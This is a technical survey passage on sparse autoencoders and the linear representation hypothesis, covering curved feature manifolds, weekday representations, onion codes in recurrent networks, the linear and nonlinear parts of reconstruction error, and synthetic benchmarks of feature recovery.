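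Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 still predicts the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, which could be mistaken for evidence that the feature has only one direction. A probe can succeed whenever the curve advances steadily along some direction, so we can learn little from its success about how the curve moves in the other five dimensions.

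They explain that the model uses a curve winding through a few dimensions because it keeps nearby counts similar and more distant ones distinguishable. Giving each of the 150 counts its own perpendicular direction would use too many dimensions, while a single line would leave neighbouring counts hard to tell apart. A side effect of the curve, which they call ringing, is that the cosine between two counts' vectors falls below zero and then rises again as the counts get further apart.

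The dictionary in this study was a crosscoder with ten million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that learns latents across several layers. Ten of the latents respond to the character count. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen at higher counts. Usually two or three are active together, and they closely reconstruct the average activation for each count, with slight kinks near the atoms. Replacing the activation's position in the six-dimensional subspace with the average for a different count changed where the model broke the line.

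Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same thing. But they say the latents impose a "complexity tax", because explaining a single quantity this way takes many small parts and their interactions. The curve is simpler, though a researcher has to suspect which variable is involved before fitting it.

Others have since studied the same task in smaller, more open models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports SAE latents with similar hill-shaped responses to position, and notes that automatically generated labels often miss these latents' role in counting. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer through training. Early on, removing the counting subspace has no effect. The curve then forms abruptly, at about the time the model starts to predict line breaks accurately.

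Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found curved arrangements in Llama 3.1 8B for age, temperature and colour as well as days. An SAE can represent such a shape with a small fixed group of atoms that spans it, or with many atoms that each cover one region. Trained SAEs did some of both, with some latents responding to narrow ranges of values and others overlapping redundantly.

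The atoms for one curve can be hard to find. If four atoms cover a circle around the origin, neighbouring atoms are perpendicular, so grouping atoms by cosine similarity won't put them together. Bhalla and colleagues instead look for latents that are active together more or less often than chance would predict. They recovered known shapes this way, but they consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to more than one thing.

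### When one curve uses up the latents

If adding atoms to a curve always lowers the loss, a common curved feature could take latents that would otherwise represent rarer features. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, modelled this as an allocation problem. Feature $i$ is active on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and its loss is $L_i(n_i)$ when $n_i$ latents represent it. Training chooses the $n_i$ to minimise

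$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces.

A feature that is simply on or off needs one latent, and a second brings no benefit. If all features are like this, $N$ latents find the $N$ most common features. For a curved feature, the loss may keep falling as $n^{-\beta}$. Suppose that every feature is like this and that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

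$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, using ten times as many latents yields only about five times as many features. A single curved feature can be enough to reduce the number of features found. In one simulation where the most common feature was curved and all the others were on-off, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues then trained SAEs on artificial shapes to see how the loss fell as latents were added. On the surfaces of spheres in six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling after 10,000 latents, with $\beta$ around 0.05. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They call this the more realistic case, since features vary in intensity. This result is their best argument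 that real SAEs may not have the problem.

The encoder probably explains the difference. Its threshold applies to the activation's component along the latent's reading direction, which depends on both angle and distance, so a latent can't cover a fixed arc at every intensity. One that switches on within 22.5 degrees of its direction at distance 1 does so within about 62 degrees at distance 2, and never at distance 0.5. A TopK encoder ranks latents against one another, and without biases that ranking is the same at every distance, so it might still divide the circle into arcs. The artificial tests used only encoders with thresholds.

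Evidence from real SAEs is inconclusive. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 by how often they fire. On logarithmic axes, frequency falls with rank at slopes of $-0.57$ and $-0.74$, which they read as an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the slope is $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative and put these SAEs in the harmless regime. Both readings assume that each latent corresponds to one feature, which is itself uncertain. Michaud and colleagues also looked for atoms packed closely together, as on a finely divided curve. Few atoms in the Gemma SAEs had a near neighbour, and in the SAE they examined most closely, those neighbours never fired.

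### One circle or seven spokes

Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear under Olah's weaker, revised definition, because the activation can still be the sum of a point in the circle's plane and contributions from other features. The remaining dispute is whether a weekday circle is one two-dimensional feature or a set of one-dimensional ones.

Engels and colleagues thought the arcs between the days might mean something, because "very early on Monday" moved Mistral's activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" moved it towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in three models, including Llama 3.1 8B, in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They reproduced the shifts, but the largest was 6.3 degrees, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

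They also asked the model to complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance outside the circle's plane, along the direction that separates late from early, changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane.

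Uncertainty about the day doesn't produce activations along the arcs between days either. When a prompt was evenly divided between two days, the activation stayed near the direction of one of them and moved 21% to 27% closer to the centre. Gupta and colleagues also measured how strongly a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. The effect was weakest along seven lines running outwards from the centre, one through each day, and stronger in between. Earlier studies had associated low sensitivity with the activations that a model normally produces, but Gupta and colleagues caution that this link may not be reliable.

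An ordinary SAE can describe seven spokes, with one atom per day and a coefficient for how definite the day is. The atoms overlap because all seven lie near a plane, but only one is active at a time, so the data determine each direction, as with the three lines in a plane. Read strictly, even Engels and colleagues' definition makes seven exact points reducible, because a line through any two of them contains two sevenths of the distribution.

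Another of their experiments bears on additivity. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and swapped in each of the other six days. If context and weekday add, the context should shift all seven activations equally, and subtracting the average of the seven should remove that shift. Within the weekday plane, the subtraction reduced the scatter around each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius, which leaves about an eighth of the squared scatter. The two contributions are therefore nearly, but not exactly, additive in this plane.

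A circle can also arise when the features are one-dimensional by construction. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder on passages from Wikipedia. Its input records which of 10,000 words occur in a passage, and it compresses this record into 1,000 numbers. Each word is a separate feature with its own direction, yet the directions for the twelve months form a circle when viewed in their two main dimensions. Neighbouring months tend to occur in the same passages, and the same circle appears in the raw word data. When words that occur together have overlapping directions, the presence of one helps the autoencoder reconstruct the other, as "December" does for "Christmas".

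The arrangement of features depends on the number of dimensions available. With twelve artificial features whose correlations run in a cycle, an autoencoder with fewer than six dimensions put them on a circle. With six to ten dimensions it arranged them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) had given some early evidence of this, as correlated features that couldn't be perpendicular ended up side by side.

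The interventions by Engels and colleagues show that the plane affects the model's answers, but they don't distinguish a circle from seven spokes, because moving a point from one day to another works equally well with either. Bhalla and colleagues moved activations gradually between days and saw the output change smoothly, which favours a continuous circle. Gupta and colleagues found that the output changed smoothly when they moved the activation at layer 28, near the end of the model, but in steps when they moved it at layer 2.

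For weekdays, the evidence now favours seven separate directions. Other curves may not separate in this way, because weekdays have only seven values. Character count has many more, and Gurnee and colleagues' ten latents overlap along the whole curve. Gupta and colleagues did not test continuous quantities such as colour.

### Positions stored by size

In all these examples, different values of a feature still point in different directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes networks that seem to reuse the same direction and change only the length. The researchers trained gated recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a single hidden vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Networks with hidden vectors of 48 to 1,024 entries all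 learned the task with at least 95% accuracy.

If each position had its own subspace, swapping that subspace between two sequences should swap the token at that position. Csordás and colleagues trained a rotation of the hidden vector to make such swaps work, assigning each rotated dimension to at most one position. They did the same with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Finally, they tried replacement by magnitude, subtracting the old token's vector and adding the new one's, both scaled according to position. The percentages show how often the network then produced the intended sequence.

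| Size of hidden vector | Subspace per position | Subspace per token pair | Replacement by magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Csordás and colleagues call the small networks' solution an onion representation. In a simplified version, the hidden vector for the sequence $A, B, A$ is

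$$v_A + 0.1\,v_B + 0.01\,v_A = 1.01\,v_A + 0.1\,v_B.$$

The largest component gives the first token. After the network outputs that token, it receives the token back as input and subtracts its contribution, so the next component becomes the largest. Both linear and nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once, but probes that removed one token at a time succeeded.

This is still a sum of vectors, so an SAE could reconstruct it. But "$A$ in first place" and "$A$ in third place" have the same direction, so a dictionary with an atom for each would contain two identical columns. Its spark would be 2, and the codes would not be unique even with one active atom. An SAE would more likely learn a single atom for $A$ with a coefficient of 1.01. A researcher would interpret that coefficient as $A$ being strongly present, but its digits record where $A$ occurs.

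The trained networks may not be quite this simple. The replacement by magnitude lets each entry of the hidden vector shrink at its own rate, so a token's direction can differ somewhat between positions. It works by adding a fixed vector for each combination of token and position, which is compatible with ordinary superposition. The failed subspace swaps don't exclude superposition either, because they required perpendicular subspaces, and dividing 64 dimensions among nine positions leaves only about seven for each. The experiments are therefore clearer evidence against separate subspaces and one-step readout than against sums of fixed directions.

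Csordás and colleagues point out that a sequence stored as an onion can only be read in order or in reverse, and that they found onions only in small networks. They suspect that transformers could learn something similar, since language models also have to fit many features into limited space, but they didn't test any transformers.

If a larger model stored information this way, an SAE could easily lose that information and still reconstruct the hidden vector well. Suppose the scale halves at each position and nine different tokens have perpendicular vectors of equal length. The ninth token then accounts for about one part in 87,000 of the hidden vector's squared length, so an SAE could leave it out completely and still explain more than 99.99% of the total.

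## What the reconstruction error reveals about nonlinearity

An SAE can lose a nonlinear code and still reconstruct the activation almost perfectly. In practice, SAEs leave much larger errors, which might come from features that a sum of fixed directions can't represent. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) is the most direct attempt to test this. It splits the error into a part that is a linear function of the activation and a part that isn't. The nonlinear part is sizeable and, in middle layers, hardly shrinks as SAEs get wider. However, its size isn't a reliable measure of how nonlinear the features are, because SAEs can produce this kind of error from exactly linear activations and nonlinear features don't always leave an error.

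### Predicting the error from the activation

In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues found that the reconstruction error of SAEs seems to level off above zero as they get wider. They suspected that activations have a dense component, such as noise, that a few atoms can't capture. Shi and colleagues report that a control with Gaussian noise supported this idea. On the noise, the error fell only as width to the power $-0.04$, compared with $-0.26$ on activations from GPT-2 small.

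Engels and colleagues ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through Gemma 2 (the 2B and 9B models) and Llama 3.1 8B. They dropped the first 200 tokens of each passage, which SAEs reconstruct more easily, and kept about 247,000 activations. They took the SAEs from two public collections, Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. For each SAE, they fitted linear regressions to 150,000 activations and tested them on the other 97,000.

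One regression predicted the squared length of the error from the activation and explained 70% to 95% of its variance. Another predicted the whole error vector and explained 15% to 72% of the variance, with lower scores for wider SAEs and for SAEs with more active latents. Each of these scores is an average over coordinates, and Shi and colleagues point out that it need not equal the share of the total squared error that the regression explains.

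Engels and colleagues call the predicted vector the linear error and the remainder the nonlinear error. Among SAEs with similar numbers of active latents, the nonlinear error was a nearly constant share of the activation's variance at every width in the middle layers of both Gemma models. In other layers, this share fell somewhat as width grew.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with about 60 latents active, their fitted curve for the total unexplained share is

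$$0.186 + 2.708\,m^{-0.317},$$

where $m$ is the number of latents. This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. In the narrower SAE, the linear and nonlinear errors were about equal, so each was roughly 15% of the activation's variance. If the nonlinear error stays at that level, nearly all of the improvement from wider SAEs comes from the linear error, as it would if wider SAEs were learning features that narrower ones had missed.

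### How the two parts differ

Several further tests suggested that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features than the linear error. Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each part of the error from the 16,384-latent SAE. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error. The latents of the SAE trained on the nonlinear error were also about five percentage points less interpretable, as scored by a language model that tried to predict when each latent would be active from a short description of it. These differences are modest and come from a single original SAE.

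Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries but replaced the encoders with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for a sparse code, with the same number of active latents per activation. The total unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error stayed almost constant. So a weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the error, although a greedy search can also miss the best code.

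They also measured how each part of the error affects the language model's loss. Replacing an activation with its reconstruction raises the loss, and adding back either the nonlinear part of the error or the rest reduced that increase roughly in proportion to the size of the part added.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) repeated the decomposition with SAEs trained only on medical text, using layer 20 of the same two Gemma models and about 195,000 question-and-answer examples. These SAEs explained up to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs and left less linear error, so a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. This fits the view that linear error comes largely from features missing from the SAE, because a narrow subject requires fewer features. The paper calls the remaining error "more purely nonlinear", but this does not mean that the model's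 features are nonlinear.

### What "nonlinear" refers to

Let $L(x)$ be the best linear prediction, with a constant term, of the SAE's reconstruction $\hat x$ from the activation $x$. Predicting the error $x - \hat x$ from $x$ then gives $x - L(x)$, so the decomposition is

$$x-\hat x = \underbrace{x-L(x)}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{L(x)-\hat x}_{\text{nonlinear error}}.$$

The nonlinear error is the difference between the SAE's output and the closest linear function of its input. It measures how nonlinear the SAE is on these activations, and its formula doesn't include the network's features.

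For instance, principal component analysis reconstructs activations with a linear map, so it has no nonlinear error on any data, even if every feature lies on a circle. An SAE has some nonlinear error on the same data because its encoder has thresholds.

By the same formula, adding the nonlinear error back to $\hat x$ gives exactly $L(x)$, a linearly transformed copy of the original activation. The test on the language model's loss therefore showed that $L(x)$ is a better substitute for the activation than the SAE's reconstruction, which could be true whether or not the model has nonlinear features.

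Linear error can come from nonlinear features. If an SAE has atoms only for the first two coordinates of the nonadditive activation $(z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$, its error is $(0, 0, z_1z_2)$. The nonzero entry is the activation's third coordinate, so a linear regression on the activation predicts the error perfectly, and all of the error counts as linear.

Engels and colleagues model the reconstruction error as the sum of features that the SAE hasn't learned, a dense component of the activation, and error that the SAE introduces. The dense component may include noise or nonlinear features, such as the onion representations in recurrent networks. They suggest that the linear error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, while the nonlinear error consists mostly of what the SAE introduces. If they are right, any nonlinear features that an SAE leaves out would be mainly in the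 linear error.

The evidence for this comes from a simulation that treated an SAE's reconstructions, which are exact sparse sums, as new activations. Noise added to these activations imitated a dense component, and noise added to the SAE's output imitated its mistakes. The estimates of the two quantities correlated with the amounts of noise added at 0.98 and 0.90. But noise added to the output is independent of the activation, so a regression could hardly have assigned it to the linear error. An SAE's real mistakes depend on the activation and may be partly predictable from it.

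### Nonlinear error from exactly linear activations

A single feature can produce nonlinear error. Suppose its strength is 0 on 90% of inputs, 1 on 5% and 2 on 5%, and the activation is always this strength times one fixed atom. The SAE has the correct atom and no bias, and its loss is the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent. Dropping an activation of strength 1 adds 1 to the squared error, and dropping one of strength 2 adds 4. If $\lambda$ is between 1 and 4, the SAE minimizes its loss by representing the activations of strength 2 and dropping those of strength 1.

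The error is then 0, 1 and 0 at strengths 0, 1 and 2, and no linear function rises and falls like this. The best linear prediction explains only 17% of the error's variance. The other 83% counts as nonlinear error and amounts to about 17% of the activation's variance. A perfect search for the code with the lowest loss would drop the same activations, so better inference wouldn't help. Engels and colleagues held the number of active latents fixed when they used gradient pursuit, so their result can't rule out this cause in real SAEs.

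Missing features can produce nonlinear error even if the SAE makes no mistakes about the features it has learned. Engels and colleagues found this in a simulation they considered a failure. They built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. To imitate an SAE, they deleted some directions and kept the exact contributions of the rest. They expected a linear regression to recover the deleted part, whatever its size. Instead, the unexplained variance followed a parabola, rising and then falling as they deleted more directions.

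Engels and colleagues suggested that random directions lack the structure of real SAE atoms, but superposition accounts for the parabola. Suppose that the features are independent and that the deleted ones supply a fraction $f$ of the variance, spread evenly over all dimensions. Every direction in the layer then carries a mixture of deleted and retained features in the same proportion. The best linear prediction of the deleted part is just $f$ times the activation, after subtracting the averages, and it leaves

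$$f(1-f)$$

of the total variance unexplained. At $f = 0.5$ this is 25%, although the activations are exactly linear and every retained coefficient is correct.

If the 31% of variance missing from the 16,384-latent SAE came entirely from features spread like this, the nonlinear error would be 21%, more than the 15% observed. Unlearned linear features could produce an error of the observed size without any nonlinearity. They would not explain why the error stays constant as the SAE gets wider, because the formula predicts that it would fall to 17% with a million latents. However, real features aren't spread evenly, and the other sources of error may change with width in ways that partly offset this fall.

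Dense noise contributes to both kinds of error. The 2026 paper *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* proves that when noise is spread evenly over $n$ perpendicular atoms, a code with $K$ active atoms captures at most a fraction of order $K\log n/n$ of it. For 60 active atoms in 4,000 dimensions, this is about 12%, ignoring constants. For Gaussian noise and coefficients of either sign, a direct calculation also shows that the code captures 12% of the noise, leaving about 78% in the linear error and 10% in the nonlinear error.

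The nonlinear error can come from a weak encoder, from weak features that the sparsity penalty suppresses, from missing features or from noise. A nearly constant total doesn't distinguish these causes from each other or from nonlinear features.

### Nonlinear features that leave no error

If the SAE for $(z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$ has a third atom along the third coordinate, it reconstructs every activation exactly, so both parts of the error are zero. The SAE appears to have found three ordinary features even though additivity has failed. A curved feature covered by many atoms also leaves almost no error of either kind.

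A small residual is not evidence that activations are sparse sums of the network's features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) nonetheless uses SAE residuals to justify assuming sparsity. It reports residuals for 14 sets of text and image representations, using SAEs with 8,192 latents. The residuals range from 0.19 to 0.40 with 32 active latents and from 0.13 to 0.32 with 128.

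The size of the residual also changes for reasons unrelated to linearity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations that are exactly linear in known features. Most types of SAE explained more variance when these features were more correlated, even though the activations were still exactly linear. The paper attributes the increase to atoms that mix correlated features.

When one direction accounts for most of the variance, an SAE can score well while reconstructing the rest poorly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models in which a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers. This direction comes largely from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens. The SAEs reconstructed it almost perfectly, so the total variance explained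 was a poor measure of how well they reconstructed everything else. For Qwen 2.5 7B, they explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models Delisle and Tan tested, the unexplained share outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33%.

Some of that error came from the training method. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the output, the error outside that direction fell by 34% for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models they tested. The dominant direction probably had less effect on the decomposition by Engels and colleagues, who excluded early tokens and averaged their scores over coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B, excluding only the first token reduces that direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

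### Other tests of linearity

Engels and colleagues also tested how well a linear regression could predict a vector's squared length from the vector itself. If a vector is a sum of perpendicular features that are each either on or off, its squared length is a linear function of the vector. The regression predicted the squared length of the activations almost perfectly, which they found reassuring for the linear representation hypothesis. It was notably worse at predicting the squared length of the nonlinear error than that of the linear error, which is one reason they think the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

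However, the product example passes this test. With on-off features, the squared length of $(z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$ is $z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2$, the sum of its coordinates. Exactly linear activations can score lower. For example, if the features are perpendicular, independent and rare, and their strengths follow an exponential distribution, the regression explains only about 75% of the variance in squared length. The test result depends on how feature strengths vary as well as on how the network combines features.

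Statistical tests usually start from a particular feature that people have labelled. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes two from 2025. Guo and colleagues tested whether embeddings fit attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than they fit randomly shuffled versions of the same attributes. Reizinger and colleagues tested whether linear decoders could predict properties such as an object's size or position from two vision networks better than chance. Both tests were positive, which rules out representations with no linear relation to these attributes, but a representation with a linear part and a large nonlinear part would also pass.

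Lee and colleagues argue that a testable version of the hypothesis must specify the model, layer, feature, data, error measure and tolerance. The hypothesis then fails if no linear readout predicts the feature to within the tolerance. A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong variable. In a network trained on moves in the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62% to 75% accurate. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. The network represented the board linearly, but in terms of "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white.

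This definition covers linear readout, but an SAE needs additivity and fixed directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. The tests above also differ in this way. If an exact linear readout exists, one still exists after an invertible linear map of the activations. But the map can change lengths and shares of variance, which can change the results of the tests that Engels and colleagues used.

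Additivity has a more direct test when a researcher can vary two features independently. Let $x_{ab}$ be the activation when the first feature has value $a$ and the second has value $b$. If their contributions add and everything else stays the same, then

$$x_{11} - x_{10} - x_{01} + x_{00} = 0.$$

For the product example, the left-hand side is $(0,0,1)$, so the test detects the failure that reconstruction error misses. Gupta and colleagues ran a test of this kind on weekdays in different contexts and found a small departure from additivity. The test needs no SAE, but it covers only the features and values that the researcher varies. A departure may also mean that the inputs changed a third feature.

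*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) tests whether the separate effects of SAE features on a model's behaviour add up to their combined effect. When the researchers steered a model on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, adding the separate effects left a residual of 0.64 on held-out cases. Allowing for interactions between pairs of features reduced it to 0.39. These interactions don't show that the activation itself is nonadditive, because later layers can respond nonlinearly to an exact sum of features.

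The researchers also compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma 3 1B, on three tasks. They recorded how often adding the features' separate effects predicted the wrong direction for the combined effect. Reconstruction error correlated only weakly with these mistakes ($-0.11$ to $-0.01$), while the residual from adding separate effects correlated more strongly (0.27 to 0.43). A smaller reconstruction error therefore did not mean that the effects of an SAE's features were more likely to add up.

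## Tests on artificial data with known features

When an SAE trained on a language model fails to find clean features, the activations may not be sparse sums of fixed directions, or the SAE may have missed directions that exist. Artificial data can separate these explanations. A researcher chooses the dictionary and the codes, builds activations from them, and compares them with what the SAE learns. In such tests SAEs miss many features even when the activations are exactly linear, so poor results on a real network are weak evidence against linearity.

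### Recovery from exactly linear data

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a test set called the Linear Representation Bench. They placed 1,000 feature directions in 768 dimensions and adjusted them until no two had a dot product above 0.1. Each feature is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, so about ten are active at a time. The data contains no noise. They trained SAEs with 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with it.

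The TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of the features. The BatchTopK variant, which fixes only the average number of active latents, recovered 84.8%, and the Matryoshka variant, whose first few latents must also reconstruct the activation by themselves, recovered 83.7%. SAEs with ReLU and JumpReLU, which sets a coefficient to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, recovered none. The average best cosine for the ReLU SAE was 0.205, compared with about 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions.

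Nonlinearity can't explain the zeros, because every SAE had the same exactly linear data. JumpReLU doesn't seem to always produce them, either. On *SynthSAEBench*, the larger set of artificial activations with correlated features, JumpReLU and BatchTopK performed almost equally well. *SynthSAEBench* adjusted the sparsity penalty during training until the SAE had the intended number of active latents, so different training settings may explain the conflicting results.

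TopK's dictionary contained most of the true features, even though Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem guarantees nothing for a dictionary with about 15,000 surplus latents. But the score doesn't account for the surplus latents. On a language model, a researcher couldn't tell which latents matched true features.

*SynthSAEBench* is a harder test. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average, and the SAEs have only 4,096 latents. About two thirds of the features belong to trees in which a feature can be active only if its parent is. *SynthSAEBench* treats each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its atom. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature was present, recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fired, and the F1 score combines the two. The best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which reached an F1 of about 0.88.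 Linear probes trained on labelled examples reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features.

The comparison is uneven because the probes had labels and the SAEs had too few latents. Even so, at least the most common features were easy to read from the activations, and the SAEs' latents detected features less accurately than the probes did. The paper concludes that the limit on performance comes from SAEs and their training, not from the linear representation hypothesis. This is true of these data because they were built from linear features, but on a language model both could be at fault.

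### Theorems for one active feature

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an SAE can recover every feature exactly in the limit where features are almost never active. Their SAE has no bias or sparsity penalty, and its encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each atom. In the limit, an activation contains at most one feature, and the dot product with that feature's atom gives its strength. The theorem assumes that no two atoms have a positive dot product, so the activation's dot products with all other atoms are zero or negative, and ReLU sets them to zero.

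This assumption leaves little room for superposition. In $d$ dimensions, at most $2d$ nonzero vectors can have pairwise dot products that are all zero or negative. A layer with 768 dimensions could therefore hold at most 1,536 such features.

Cui and colleagues also state that the solution is unique if the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features. For a plain ReLU encoder, this can't be true in general. A counterexample has four features in a plane, with atoms pointing right, left, up and down. An SAE can use these atoms, all rotated by the same angle, as both its encoder and decoder directions. Each opposite pair of latents reconstructs the activation's component along their shared axis, so the four latents together reconstruct every point exactly. The loss is zero at every angle, although the rotated atoms usually match none of the features. Allowing only one active latent,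 as TopK does with $k = 1$, removes these false solutions.

Tang and colleagues show the same problem in a model trained on four features. Its loss is almost zero, but its learned directions match none of the true ones. They also prove that training can stop at a solution with a positive loss. For example, a model might have two perpendicular features to learn and two latents, only one of which can be active at a time. If the first latent responds to both features and its atom lies halfway between them, its reconstruction of each feature misses half of the squared length. No small change to this latent reduces the loss. The second latent is never selected, so it gets no gradient and can't learn either feature.

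Researchers often restart latents that never fire, pointing them at activations the SAE reconstructs badly. This would let the second latent escape. When Tang and colleagues did this for an SAE on Llama 3.1 8B, the final loss fell, as their analysis predicts. They do not show how often training gets stuck in this way.

Their analysis considers only inputs with exactly one active feature. This approximates the full loss well if each of $n$ features is active with a probability well below $1/n$. In their benchmark the probability is $10/n$, and only about one input in 2,300 has exactly one active feature. The 84.9% therefore comes from conditions the theory doesn't cover.

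### Codes that a one-layer encoder misses

When several features are active, an encoder can fail even if it has the right dictionary. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt demonstrated this amortisation gap for SAEs in 2025. A small example, adapted from Cui and colleagues, shows why it occurs.

The three atoms 120 degrees apart, $(0,1)$, $(\sqrt3/2,-1/2)$ and $(-\sqrt3/2,-1/2)$, combined with the code $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, give an activation of about $(0.17, 0.3)$. The dot products of this activation with the atoms are 0.3, 0 and $-0.3$, so applying ReLU gives the code $(0.3, 0, 0)$, which misses the second feature. A search over nonnegative codes with at most two active atoms finds $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, the only such code that reproduces the activation exactly.

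Better encoder weights can't solve this for every input, because each latent has only one encoder direction, with or without a threshold. When features 1 and 2 are active, the first latent's encoder direction must be orthogonal to the second atom, which means it points along $(1/\sqrt3, 1)$. When features 1 and 3 are active, it must point along $(-1/\sqrt3, 1)$ instead.

In the original example, the true code is $(0.7, 0.5, 0.3)$. The three atoms sum to zero, so this code produces the same activation as $(0.4, 0.2, 0)$, and no method could tell the two codes apart from the activation alone. Cui and colleagues call this loss of features "feature vanishing". A better search would recover one of the two missing features, but at the wrong strength, and still miss the other.

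Giving the SAE a better search helps when the dictionary is already correct, but using that search during training can produce a worse dictionary. One such search, matching pursuit, picks the atom that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. On *SynthSAEBench*, SAEs that used matching pursuit reconstructed the activations best but were poor at finding the true features. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256, these SAEs explained more of the variance while their atoms matched the true features less well. The researchers think the search uses the overlap between features to improve the fit.

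### Too many active atoms

The number of active latents is usually a guess, and a wrong guess can produce a poor dictionary. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a toy model to compress 32 features, each active on 5% of inputs, into eight dimensions. The model dropped the ten features that mattered least to its loss and kept 22, about one of which is active on a typical input. Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 atoms on the compressed data and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with the best-matching atom was at least 0.90. Results are averages over three runs.

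| Active atoms allowed | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

The reconstruction error fell by a factor of 34 while recovery dropped sharply, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction error would have selected the worst dictionary. A possible reason is that the spark condition can't hold for more than four active atoms, because any nine vectors in eight dimensions are linearly dependent. With 128 atoms to choose from, eight suitable ones can rebuild almost any activation, so allowing nine or 13 active atoms hardly restricts the dictionary.

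However, a later result casts doubt on the size of the effect. Bal retrained the SAEs with settings that make each run exactly repeatable, and the one with 13 active atoms recovered 18 of the 22 features instead of two or three. Bal attributes the change to different final weights. But the first three runs had a standard deviation of only six percentage points, so some detail of the training must have a large effect.

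*SynthSAEBench* found a more gradual effect. As the number of active latents rose from 15 to 45, the latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but fired more often when the features were absent. No setting gave near-perfect detection.

An L1 penalty avoids a fixed $k$ but shrinks the coefficients. To measure this, Bal kept the active atoms of each trained SAE fixed and adjusted only their coefficients to minimise the reconstruction error. The TopK SAE's coefficients barely changed, but the L1 SAE's rose by 22.5% on average, so a user who compares feature strengths in an L1 SAE is working with values that are too low.

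### Absorption and hedging

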